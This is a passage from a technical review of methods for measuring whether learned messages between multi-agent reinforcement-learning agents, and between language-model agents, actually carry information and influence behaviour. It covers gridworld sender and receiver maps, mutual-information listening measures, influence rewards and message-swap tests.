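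The baseline can be the receiver's policy with no message, its average policy across words, weighted by how often the sender uses each, or its policy after one rival word. The choice matters in any explanation of this kind. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) mapped how much each input contributes to a model's predictions and found that changing the baseline can change which inputs look important. It concluded that nobody can interpret such a map without knowing its baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the baseline defines what it means for an input to be absent.

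Replacing a message with zeros to represent silence does not necessarily give a neutral baseline for measuring a word's effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose internal values researchers often set to zero to see what changes. In *Learning to cooperate*, the message remains part of the receiver's input throughout the episode, so the receiver is never trained on silence. If the corridor's receiver happened to go left from cell 3 with probability 0.7 when its message was all zeros, A would seem to add 0.2 to that probability and B to subtract 0.6. B's effect would look three times as large as A's only because of how the network happens to handle an unfamiliar input.

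Some agents do meet silence in training. In one game by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, agents can exchange words only when they are in adjacent cells, and otherwise the message is zero. The receiver learns how to act on a zero, but the zero also carries information, because it means the partner is not adjacent. Eccles and colleagues dealt with the problem during training by running the receiver's network a second time with all messages set to zero. They trained this second output to predict the policy that the receiver followed with the messages. The best such prediction is the average of the policies that follow different messages, so for these agents the silent baseline is approximately an average over words.

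A researcher can also calculate that average directly, by running the receiver once with each word and weighting the results by how often the sender uses it:

π(a | x, average) = Σₘ P(m | x) π(a | x, m)

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this baseline to reward agents for influencing one another. At cell 3 the average probability of left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the difference for left is +0.4 after A and −0.4 after B. It is important to average the policies rather than the messages, because the receiver has never received an input halfway between A and B, and a single run with one could give a quite different answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes the same distinction for language models between inserting an average value and averaging the effects of many values.

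The average baseline makes the effect of common words look small. If the sender used A four times as often as B, the average probability of left at cell 3 would be 0.74. The difference would shrink to +0.16 for A and grow to −0.64 for B, even though the receiver would respond to each word as before.

The weights can also change from cell to cell. Suppose the receiver goes left from cell 2 with the same probabilities as from cell 3. Few receivers with word B reach cell 2, so nine in eleven of those about to make their second move there have word A. Weighted by these local frequencies, the average probability of left is about 0.75, and the difference for A is only +0.15. With the overall frequencies of the two words, it would be +0.4, as in cell 3. Local weights compare the receiver's behaviour with what is normal in each cell, so the word's effect seems to fade as the receiver follows its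 route. Overall weights are better for showing what the receiver does with the word in different places.

Subtracting the policy after a rival word avoids the question of weights. At cell 3, the difference between A and B is +0.8 for left. All three baselines give A and B opposite effects, but of different sizes:

| Baseline at cell 3 | Probability of left under the baseline | Difference for A | Difference for B |
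|---|---|---|---|
| No message (hypothetical response) | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average over words as used | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| The other word | 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B | +0.8 | −0.8 |

With a larger vocabulary, the result depends on which rival word the researcher picks. Two words that both send the receiver left would show no difference at cell 3, however much each changed the receiver's behaviour compared with the average. Wolff and colleagues avoided this problem by trying every word and keeping the largest change. This method will not miss a strong effect, but the change may come from a word that the sender would never use in that situation. Adding words can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so comparing agents with vocabularies of different sizes is risky.

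Reducing each cell to one number is often convenient. Eccles and colleagues summed the absolute differences over all actions and trained receivers to make this sum large. At cell 3, with the average baseline, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Jaques and colleagues and Wolff and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is often given in nats.

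A simpler summary is how often the most probable action changes. Mini and colleagues copied values that seemed to track the goal from the network's run on one maze into its run on another. At a fork in the path, this changed the most probable action in 40% of 200 mazes when the goals were in different places, and in 11% when they were in the same place. The 11% is a kind of baseline, because the goal's location stayed the same in those swaps. This measure misses any change in probabilities that leaves the most probable action the same. It would count a word that raised the probability of left from 0.49 to 0.51, but not one that raised it from 0.6 to 0.9.

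## What maps revealed in a gridworld navigation task

This method began with *Learning to cooperate*, in which Kajić, Aygün and Precup mapped the words that agents invented for a small navigation task. They compare the task to a tourist asking a stranger for directions. The stranger knows where the destination is, speaks once and stays behind.

### The task

Kajić and colleagues used five floor plans of 5 × 5 cells that differ only in their walls: Pong, Four room, Two room, Flower and Empty room. The receiver starts in the centre, and the goal appears in a random free cell. The sender sees the goal's cell but not the receiver, and sends one word at the start of each episode. The receiver sees its own cell and the word, which stays in view, and moves up, down, left or right. It has no memory. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

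After each move that did not reach the goal, the episode ended with probability 1 − γ, where γ was the receiver's discount factor. Episodes lasted 3, 5 or 10 steps on average, depending on γ. The random endings penalised long routes, as discounting does.

Some teams had up to five senders. Each sender sees the goal and chooses a word without knowing what the others choose, and the receiver gets all the words, each labelled by sender. If M senders have N words each, the number of possible messages is

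C = Nᴹ,

which Kajić and colleagues call the channel capacity. A capacity of 16 could mean one sender with 16 words, two with four words each, or four with two. They tried capacities from 3 to 64, trained every team for 20 million steps and kept the best learning and exploration rates, which left about 180,000 experiments.

Kajić and colleagues compared the communicating teams with two baselines. In one, the sender's words were random, so the receiver could do no better than search every cell. In the other, a single agent saw the goal and walked there itself. The communicating teams did about as well as the single agent and came close to the theoretical maximum, so the words gave the receiver nearly all the information it needed. Pairs of one sender and one receiver often learned faster than the single agent, but the researchers suspect that they had not tuned the single agent's network well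 enough.

### Eight messages for 24 goals

In every layout, the return rose roughly linearly with each added message and then levelled off, at about four messages in Pong and at eight or nine in the other layouts. Teams in the Empty room therefore did not need a separate message for each of the 24 cells where the goal can be.

Fewer messages are enough because the receiver finds some goals on the way to others. A message that sends it along a shortest route works for every goal on that route, so a team needs only enough messages to cover all the goals with shortest routes. Kajić and colleagues put this number at four in Pong and eight elsewhere. In the Empty room, for example, eight cells are two moves from the centre, and a shortest route can pass through only one of them, so the team needs at least eight routes. Eight are also enough to reach the other 16 cells.

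With fewer than eight messages, some routes have to be longer. The table gives the best possible results in the Empty room with γ = 0.9, assuming that four messages divide the floor into areas of six cells:

| Messages | Receiver's routes | Average moves to the goal | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | one search of all 24 cells | 12.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | four searches of six cells each | 3.5 | 0.78 |
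| 8 | eight shortest routes | 2.5 | 0.86 |

The team can play perfectly with eight messages, even though these carry at most 3 bits and identifying one of 24 cells takes about 4.6 bits. The receiver makes up the difference by walking until it finds the goal, so the sender never has to report the goal's exact location. Kajić and colleagues describe this as a form of lossless compression because play remains perfect, but the messages do lose information about the goal.

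Walls can also reduce how much the sender needs to communicate, because they limit the routes the receiver can take. Pong has 14 shortest routes, counted across all destination cells, and the Empty room has 64. With only three or four messages, teams came closer to the maximum in layouts with fewer routes (r = 0.42). The effect shrank as capacity grew and eventually reversed, and in Pong the return fell when teams had more than five messages. The extra messages may not have caused this fall, because each point on the capacity curve averages teams with different numbers of senders.

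### Regions and routes

The published single-sender maps come from 15 runs, one for each combination of five layouts and three vocabulary sizes (three, four and nine words). Most words cover a connected patch of floor. With three words, one word covers the goals left of the centre in Pong, and one covers the goals right of the centre in the Two room layout. With four words, the patches match the rooms of the Four room layout and divide the Flower and Empty room layouts into equal, symmetrical areas. With nine words, most words each cover the goals along one shortest route, and a few cover a single cell.

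Kajić and colleagues also published receiver maps for the Empty room with four words. After each word, the receiver sweeps through the word's region, visiting every cell once before it returns to a cell it has already visited. A route of this kind might look as follows in the upper right quarter of the floor:

| | Centre column | Fourth column | Fifth column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | | ↓ | ← |
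| **Second row** | | ↓ | ↑ |
| **Middle row** | start → | → | ↑ |

The receiver visits six cells by going right twice, up twice, left once and down once. Three rotated copies of this route cover the other 18 cells.

The two kinds of map don't always match. In Pong with three words, the sender uses word 1 for goals on the left. The receiver enters the left corridor and has to turn up or down. Because it has no memory, it cannot search one branch and then try the other. It makes the same turn every time and reaches the other branch only through a random exploratory move. The sender map suggests that the word works for the whole left side, but the receiver's route covers only part of it.

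The tidy patches must come from the receiver's movement, and they don't show that the sender has a concept of a region. The sender's input is a list of 25 numbers, with a 1 for the goal's cell and 0 for the rest, so it contains no information about which cells are neighbours. The agents earn the most reward when the sender picks the word whose route reaches the goal soonest. Each route moves from one cell to a neighbouring one, so the goals for one word tend to be connected. If both agents play well, a researcher could predict most of the sender map from the receiver maps alone, by tracing every route from the centre and giving each cell to the word whose route reaches it first.

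### Place, direction or route

Kajić and colleagues interpret some words as places ("upper left room") and others as directions ("left" or "up"). They also compare words in the Empty room to route instructions such as "Go 1 step up, 1 right, 1 up". But *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language* (2021) points out that they did not try to tie the agents' signals to any human language.

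It is hard to choose between these glosses because the receiver always starts in the centre. From there, "the goal is on the left", "go left" and "take the left-hand route" all call for the same first move. The glosses make different predictions if the receiver starts somewhere else. For the six-cell route above, they are:

| Gloss | From the centre | From the bottom left corner |
|---|---|---|
| "Upper right region" | enters the region and searches it | crosses the floor to the region and searches it |
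| "Right" | goes right until it meets the wall | goes right along the bottom row and stops in the corner |
| "Right, right, up, up, left, down" | visits all six cells | ends diagonally below and to the left of the centre |

The receiver maps from the Empty room are evidence against a message meaning only a direction, since a receiver that sweeps a region has to turn. They are also evidence against it meaning a memorised list of moves, because a receiver without memory cannot track its place in the list. The message could still name a place or trigger a learned move in each cell along the route.

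If the arrows in cells away from the route pointed towards the region from every side, the word would work like the name of a place. Kajić and colleagues discuss only the routes that start in the centre. Even a complete map would be hard to interpret, because during training the receiver left its route only when it explored, on between 1% and 15% of its moves. An arrow pointing the wrong way in a far corner might reflect a lack of practice there.

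A better test would train the agents with random starting cells. A sender that saw only the goal could then usefully report only the goal's location, and the receiver would have to work out the direction from its own position. *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (2022) uses random starting points in an open space rather than a grid, and its sender sees the receiver's position. But the goal is always in the middle, so "you are on the right" and "go left" again describe the same situations. Both the start and the goal have to vary to separate place from direction.

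In the mazes of *Over-communicate no more* (2022), the speaker sees both the listener and the goal. At every step it can send one of four words or stay silent, so it can guide the listener turn by turn without having to name a place. Kajić and colleagues' sender could not do this because it never saw the receiver and spoke only once. So what the designers let the sender see partly determines whether a word describes a place or a direction.

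Biologists have moved the starting point in experiments with honeybees, whose dance gives the distance and direction of food from the hive. *Honeybees Use Dance Communication to Form Expectations of Landscape* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes bees that had followed a dance about a feeder along a gravel road. Researchers released some from the hive and others from two other sites. Bees released where there was a similar path flew about as far and as straight as those released from the hive. Bees released where there was none flew farther and searched more widely. Following a fixed distance and direction would not explain this difference, so the bees seem to have combined the dance with what they knew of the landscape.

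Researchers can also measure how well each interpretation fits. In *An emergent communication framework for honeybee waggle dance*, Siregar, Le and Alhama (2026) gave agents maps of ten landmarks joined by routes, and the sender described the location of food with two numbers. The researchers calculated how much information each number carried about direction, straight-line distance and distance along the shortest route. When both agents had the same map, the first number mostly encoded direction in several runs, and the second was more closely related to route distance. When their maps only partly overlapped, both numbers mostly encoded direction. The agents did not learn to use straight-line distance. Plotting the food's location for each message could easily have hidden this, because places that are far away in a straight line tend to be far away by route too.

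The same approach can rule out a proposed meaning for a message. For example, *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) checked whether messages from an agent with a map told its partner the best next action, and found no strong sign that they did.

### Two senders and two axes

Kajić and colleagues make their strongest claim about language for teams with several senders. When two senders had two words each, they divided the floor in different ways. In Pong, the first used one word for "up" and the other for "down", while the second had words for "left" and "right". Neither knew what the other sent, and they shared only the reward. Kajić and colleagues treat the two words as one message and see in it a basic form of compositional structure, in which the message's meaning follows from the meanings of its words.

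The designers, however, set the number of parts at two by providing two senders. The divisions crossed because the agents needed four different messages, one for each area. To give each area its own pair of words, each sender had to use each word for two areas, and the two senders had to split the areas along different lines. If both had used their words for left and right, the receiver could have told only two areas apart.

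This happens even when there is no space to divide. *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds* (Barrett, 2007) simulated two independent senders and one receiver in a game with four unrelated states. The agents learned by adding balls to urns, as in the simplest signalling games. About three quarters of the runs approached a perfect code, in which each sender's words divided the states into two pairs and the two senders' words together identified the state. In the other runs, the agents succeeded about three times in four. Barrett argues that such categories can be purely conventional, because other divisions would have worked equally well.

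There are three ways to split the four quarters of a floor into two pairs: left and right, top and bottom, or the two diagonals. If two senders each use a different division, the receiver can identify every quarter. For example, one sender might say "left" or "right" while the other uses a single word for both the upper left and lower right quarters, and neither would have a word for "up". If all three combinations of divisions were equally common, a third of successful runs would combine left-right with top-bottom by chance. Kajić and colleagues show five selected two-sender runs and don't report how often this combination occurred, so we can't tell whether the agents favoured it.

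A code can also look compositional on the sender maps even when the receiver treats every pair of words as a single unit. Freeborn gives the example of one sender that says "dress" or "suit" and another that says "red" or "blue". If the second sender replaced "red" with an unfamiliar word, "rouge", a receiver that interpreted each word separately could still tell that "dress, rouge" means some kind of dress. But the receiver in the standard model learns a separate response for each pair, so it has learned no response to "dress, rouge".

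Each pair originally carries 2 bits. After the replacement, half the messages contain the new word. If those messages now carry no information, the average falls to 1 bit. If they still distinguish dresses from suits, they carry 1 bit each and the average falls only to 1.5. Freeborn simulated a simple network that learns a response to each word separately and then strongly favours the act that both words support. It lost only about half a bit, as expected of a receiver that interprets each word separately.

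Kajić and colleagues' receiver is also a network with a separate input for each sender, so it might pass this test, but they didn't try it. Instead, in teams with five senders, they replaced one sender's word with a random word from its vocabulary, measured the return over 1,000 episodes, and repeated this for every sender. The return fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the sender. In some teams with very large drops, one sender had a word for each half of the floor, and losing this distinction reduced the return especially sharply.

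This test shows that the receiver used the words and that some senders mattered more than others. It does not show that the receiver understood each word separately, since changing one word also changes the whole message. The unequal contributions are not surprising. The listed capacities imply that five senders had two words each, which allows 32 messages. Three such senders would have been enough for eight routes, so the other two could be largely redundant.

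The 88% figure is puzzling, though, because a single random draw from two words leaves the original word in place half the time, so the average return should fall by no more than about 50%. Perhaps the researchers always substituted the other word, or drew a new one at every step. If they always used the other word, the test measured the effect of false information, which may do more damage than no information.

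A numerical score avoids relying on a few attractive pictures. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, trained a speaker to tell a listener which objects to collect on a 5 × 5 grid. The speaker could send up to 20 symbols, so the design did not fix how many parts a message had. Bogin and colleagues then measured whether each concept, such as "red" or "two", had its own symbol:

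CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(v | c) p(c | v)

Here C is the set of concepts, not the channel capacity, and v is the symbol that most strongly indicates concept c. The score is 1 if each concept has exactly one symbol and no two concepts share a symbol. With five colours and three numbers, the best method averaged 0.62. A code that gave each task a fixed, randomly chosen string of symbols scored 0.12, although it was just as unambiguous.

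One code with a score of 0.74 was only partly structured. It used 7 for yellow, 2 for red and 6 for one, so "one yellow" was 7, 6 and "one red" was 2, 6. But "three grey" was a single symbol, 1, and "three blue" was another, 9. A researcher who saw only the yellow and red messages would have thought the code was perfectly regular.

### Agents that both send and receive

In the foraging games of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, every agent both sends and receives messages. In the main game, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with two items, and each sees the score of only one item. They succeed if they pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time, within ten steps. At every step, each agent sends one of four words. By default, the agents cannot see each other, so neither can learn from the other's movements.

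An agent may need several words to report both a score and a location, so Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues analysed the whole string of words from each episode instead of mapping single words. They trained a simple classifier on 3,500 strings and tested it on 1,500 more. The classifier identified an item's row, column and score range more often than chance. Like a sender map, this result shows that the strings contained information about location, but doesn't show how the partner used it.

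Topographic similarity is the correlation between how different two messages are and how different the items' positions and scores are. It was about 0.31 for groups of three agents with four words, and would be much higher if similar situations always got similar messages.

Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of episodes together, but in only 6.5% when each was paired with a copy of itself. Each had learned to interpret its partner's code but not its own. Kajić and colleagues could not have seen this, because their senders only sent words and never received them.

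Training agents in groups of three raised their success rate with copies of themselves to 94.4%. An agent that meets two partners in turn can respond to both in the same way only if they use words similarly, which pushes the group towards one code. Agents trained in pairs that also practised with their own copies reached 96.8%. In a ring of 15 agents that trained only with their neighbours and themselves, similarity of language and success both declined gradually as the distance between agents around the ring increased.

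These skills did not transfer well to new floor plans. Groups of three that succeeded in about 96% of episodes on the 5 × 5 grid succeeded in only 33% on a 9 × 9 grid, and adding a single obstacle in the middle of the 5 × 5 grid cut their success to 53%. The words may have been tied to particular cells or routes, but the agents may also have had trouble moving around an unfamiliar floor. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving agents the goal's location directly on the new floor and checking whether they could reach it without words.

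## Testing whether the receiver acts on a word

A sender map is made from the sender's network alone, so it looks the same whether the receiver acts on every word or none. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose words looked meaningful but had almost no effect on any agent's behavior.

The two halves of communication have separate definitions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over an episode depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would if the message input were all zeros.

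Lowe and colleagues call these definitions very loose, and most agents with a channel meet them to some degree. A receiver that turned left after every word and right after zeros would count as listening, though it could not tell one word from another. So researchers need to measure how much an agent signals or listens. Lowe and colleagues surveyed the measures then in use and found that most covered only signalling. Plots of which messages agents sent in which situations usually covered only signalling too, and a sender map is a plot of this kind.

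### Three measures from one formula

The main measures all use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For words m and actions a it is

I = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where p(a, m) is the share of cases in which word m and action a occur together. If the word and the action are unrelated, the result is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The measures differ in whose action they use and where the probabilities come from:

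| Measure | Action | Source of the probabilities | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker consistency** | the sender's own next action | counts over many episodes | words about what the sender sees |
| **Instantaneous coordination** | the receiver's next action | counts over many episodes | words whose effect depends on the situation |
| **Causal influence of communication** | the receiver's next action | the receiver's policy in one situation, with each word inserted in turn | effects that take more than one step |

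Jaques and colleagues had proposed the first two, with speaker consistency scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the corridor example, speaker consistency would be zero because the sender never moves. If we replace the action in the formula with the goal's location, the word carries ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, of information about the goal.

Instantaneous coordination can be zero even when the receiver always heeds the message. In the case that Lowe and colleagues describe, two players each choose between two actions, and the payoffs change at random every round. Player 1 truthfully announces its action, and player 2 makes the best reply. A simplified version has just two payoff tables, which are equally common:

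| | Player 1 announces action 1 | Player 1 announces action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching pays** | player 2 takes action 1 | player 2 takes action 2 |
| **Differing pays** | player 2 takes action 2 | player 2 takes action 1 |
| **Both tables pooled** | each action half the time | each action half the time |

The announcement always determines player 2's action, but the pooled counts are the same after both announcements, so the measure is zero.

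The same thing can happen on a floor plan. Suppose A means "the goal is in the middle" and B means "there are goals at both ends". A receiver in cell 2 should go right after A and left after B, and a receiver in cell 4 should do the opposite. Counts that ignore location would show no relation between word and move, but the relation would be obvious in the receiver maps.

A positive value of instantaneous coordination is sufficient evidence of listening only if nothing else links the word to the action. Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient without this condition. But if both agents can see a lamp, and whenever it is lit the sender says A and the receiver goes left, the value will be high even if the receiver ignores the word.

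Causal influence of communication avoids both problems because it relies on intervention. The researcher holds the situation x fixed, inserts each word by hand and reads the action probabilities from the receiver's policy:

CIC(x) = Σₘ P(m) Σₐ π(a | x, m) ln [π(a | x, m) / π(a | x, average)]

The average policy is the weighted mean over words, and it is also the baseline for difference maps. The researcher then averages the result over many situations.

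The published algorithm takes the weights P(m) from the sender's policy in the situation at hand. If the sender always uses the same word in that situation, the word gets a weight of 1, the average policy equals the policy after that word, and the measure is zero. So if the payoffs fully determined player 1's choice, the algorithm would also fail to detect player 2's listening. Weighting the two announcements equally would give ln 2 for each payoff table.

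### A false sign of communication

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-round games with payoff tables of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8, and vocabularies of 4, 6 and 10 words. Each agent had its own payoffs, and their interests overlapped only partly. Both agents could see both sets of payoffs. One agent, picked at random, sent a word, the other replied with a word, and then both acted at the same time.

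When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents learned no signals. The researchers then drew new payoffs for each round, and the agents' words began to predict their own actions. In the 2×2 game, speaker consistency reached 0.202, compared with 0.001 for random words and a maximum of 0.693. The agents seemed to be announcing their moves.

To check, the researchers trained new agents and replaced every word with a random one before the other agent saw it. These words could not have helped anyone, yet speaker consistency was almost the same:

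| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled words | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the word output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for words and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling did not reduce the reward either. In the 2×2 game it averaged 1.43 by default and 1.42 with scrambled words.

This happened because the network produced words and actions from two output layers on top of shared layers. For the network to choose actions well, the shared layers have to separate situations that call for different actions. The word output layer receives the same values as the action output layer, so its words tend to differ between those situations too.

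For example, suppose the shared layers produce the number +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and the two actions are equally common. The word output multiplies this number by a weight for each word and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. If the untrained weights happen to be 0.5 for word 1 and −0.3 for word 2, the agent uses word 1 with probability 0.69 before action 1 and 0.31 before action 2. Speaker consistency is then 0.074 nats before any training of the word output.

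With separate networks, most of the effect disappeared. Lowe and colleagues write that it vanished completely, but about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 game.

The agents could have learned to use these accidental signals, since the words predicted actions. To find out why they didn't, the researchers trained other networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its word. Leaving out the word hardly reduced accuracy, because the payoffs already contained nearly the same information. Agents that remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm showed the same pattern. In the 2×2 game, their speaker consistency was 0.169 by default, 0.195 with scrambled words and 0.016 with separate networks.

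Lowe and colleagues suspect this can happen wherever words and actions share layers. The sender in *Learning to cooperate* only speaks, so it has no action output to cause the problem. The treasure finder that Eccles and colleagues trained has shared layers, so a table of its symbols is weak evidence until someone tests how the collector responds to them.

The influence measurements confirmed that the words in the matrix games did very little, though the published numbers are easy to misread:

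| Payoff table | Words | Minimum influence | Average influence | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2×2** | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| **4×4** | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| **8×8** | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

An average of 1.408 nats is more than a choice between two actions can carry. The minimum values equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the vocabulary sizes, and Lowe and colleagues describe the minimum as the value when changing the word has no effect. Only the excess over the minimum therefore measures influence. In the 2×2 game, that excess is about 3% of the possible maximum of 0.693 nats.

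The published algorithm would give a minimum of zero, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains the difference. One guess is that the calculation weighted all words equally and divided by the word's probability one time too many, which would add exactly these amounts.

### Influence at each cell

A receiver map is already an intervention, because the researcher chooses the word and places the receiver in each cell. The researcher can therefore use the same runs of the network to calculate the causal influence at every cell.

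In the corridor, the receiver at cell 3 goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so the average is 0.5. The divergence of its policy after A from the average policy is

0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The divergence after B is also 0.531 bits, and so is the mean over the two words, which is the mutual information between word and action at cell 3. The word carries 1 bit about which side the goal is on, so only about half of that information shows up in the receiver's first move, even though the move is correct nine times in ten.

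An influence map separates cases that look alike on a map of best actions. For two equally common words:

| Probability of left after A | Probability of left after B | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, the best-action arrows point left after A and right after B, though the word hardly matters in the third. In the last row, the receiver turns back whichever word it hears.

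As with difference maps, the result depends on the weights. If the receiver responds at cell 2 as it does at cell 3, the word's influence there is 0.531 bits with equal weights but 0.335 bits with local weights, because most receivers that reach cell 2 have word A. The lower figure is the mutual information at cell 2 in actual play.

Averaging over a whole floor can hide the few places where a word matters. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its mean on fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high at these moments and low otherwise. On a floor plan, these moments might occur at junctions, with corridors between them where the receiver keeps walking.

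Like Skyrms's measure of information, influence does not depend on whether the response is right. If the corridor's receiver swapped its responses to A and B, the influence at cell 3 would still be 0.531 bits.

### Removing, scrambling and overriding messages

Researchers can test whether listening helps by changing the messages and measuring the reward. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on switching the channel off after training, because the unfamiliar input of zeros may itself make the network fail. They recommend training one team with a channel and another without it, each from scratch. A higher reward with the channel is good evidence of communication, but an equal reward does not rule it out, because the team without a channel may have learned some other way to coordinate.

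Scrambling avoids unfamiliar inputs because the receiver still gets words from its usual vocabulary. Lowe and colleagues scrambled words throughout training to see which patterns arise when words cannot matter. Kajić and colleagues replaced words only after training, so the fall in reward included any harm from misleading the receiver and could exceed the benefit of communicating.

Several controls together can separate these effects. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes tests that compare the learned messages with a special symbol for silence and that pair mismatched agents. If messages help matched pairs but not mismatched ones, the benefit probably comes from a shared code rather than from the mere presence of an input. Another test changes what the sender observes and records whether its usual word changes.

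A more specific test is to force one word and check for the behaviour that its gloss predicts. Eccles and colleagues let their treasure game run for 100 steps, then overrode the channel with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel and measured how long the collector took to get near the bottom of that tunnel. The average time fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1 in the run with the median reward, and from 85.4 to 41.3 in the best run. This is much better evidence than the table of symbols, because the collector went to the tunnel that the finder's use of the symbol suggested.

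If every weight on the receiver's message input is zero, the receiver cannot act on a word. Nonzero weights do not prove that it does, because in the matrix games the message weights were about as large as those on the payoffs, and the words still had almost no effect.

### Training agents to influence and to listen

Researchers have also used these measures as training targets, to help agents escape babbling. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent the reward

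r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the task and c is the agent's influence on others, measured as the divergence of their policies from the average over what the agent might have done instead. They proved that, in expectation, this rewards mutual information between the agents' actions.

The agents played two games in which they gathered apples and did better as a group if they restrained their greed. In the first experiment they had no message channel, but one influencer learned to move only when it was chasing an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there were apples outside the neighbour's view.

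Jaques and colleagues then added a message channel and rewarded agents for messages that influenced others. These agents learned faster and earned more for most of training than agents whose messages earned only the task reward. In one game, the best setting gave the message policy no task reward. The researchers argue that a message has to be useful to influence the receiver, because the receiver's actions are trained only on the task and it can ignore messages that don't help.

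As evidence, they report that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The comparison covered 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, so some of the correlation may come from some runs in which the agents learned everything better.

Eccles and colleagues tried a similar influence reward and found no significant gain. They instead trained signalling and listening directly. A signalling term pushed the sender to use all its words about equally often overall, but to be fairly predictable in any one situation. A listening term pushed the receiver's policy away from the policy it would follow without messages. This term included the effect of all earlier messages, so it covered delayed effects that the one-step measure misses.

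They tested these terms in the treasure game and in a simpler one. In the simpler game the sender sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 words, and the receiver sees another digit and has to give the sum. The table shows the share of 50 runs that did clearly better than was possible without communication:

| Added to training | Sum of digits | Treasure game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
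| Listening term | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling term | 98% | 84% |
| Both terms | 100% | 94% |

With the influence reward, none of the 50 runs of the digit game succeeded. Eccles and colleagues argue convincingly that they failed because the reward gives the sender no reason to use different words for different digits. For a fixed receiver, the most influential word is the same whichever digit the sender sees.

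They also point out that most policies that maximise their two terms would earn little reward, because a sender can report useless facts and a receiver can respond to words in unhelpful ways. Even successful finders often reported on only one tunnel. High signalling or listening scores are poor evidence of useful communication in agents trained to produce them, and reward or an override test is a better guide.

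Researchers still use influence as a training target. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), one agent learns to model the environment and sends messages to a second agent, which acts. Removing the influence term slowed learning and, in some cases, lowered final performance.

### Do language-model agents act on each other's messages?

Agents built on language models raise the same problem, even when nobody has trained them to invent a code. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening and influence to models that pass each other internal values instead of text. It compares the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, and with a message of similar length about a different problem.

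On a set of school mathematics problems, messages changed the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by only −1.00 percentage points. It would be natural to conclude that the model ignored them. But a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and having the right content was worth 5.17 points compared with the wrong message:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

On harder problems, the same model gained 15.00 points, and it still gained 8.33 when the message was about a different problem. More than half the gain therefore did not depend on the message's specific content. Zhang and Emu also found that large changes in the receiver's predictions did not reliably come with gains in accuracy, so measures of influence can't replace measures of benefit.

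Swapping messages gave a clearer result in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026). On an artificial task, the right message raised accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message from an example with a different answer lowered it to 9.3%. When the researchers changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% of cases its answer matched the new fact.

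On natural science questions, accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with the wrong ones. The receiver relied heavily on the messages' content, since accuracy was 34.0 points lower with wrong messages than with right ones. But the right messages improved accuracy by only 8.2 points over no messages, so a scrambling test alone would have made communication look about four times as valuable as it was.

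Receivers can also rely too heavily on messages. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept the receiver's task and evidence fixed and compared its answers when it received no message, the original message, or a message with the opposite conclusion. Messages often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But when it would have been right without a message, an incorrect one changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers examined, the receiver copied the sender's wrong answer.

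A receiver may also fail to use a message because using it takes too much work. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, sent a model a compressed but complete table of 1,024 entries and asked it for one of them. The model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. The information had reached the receiver every time, so the three errors were the receiver's.

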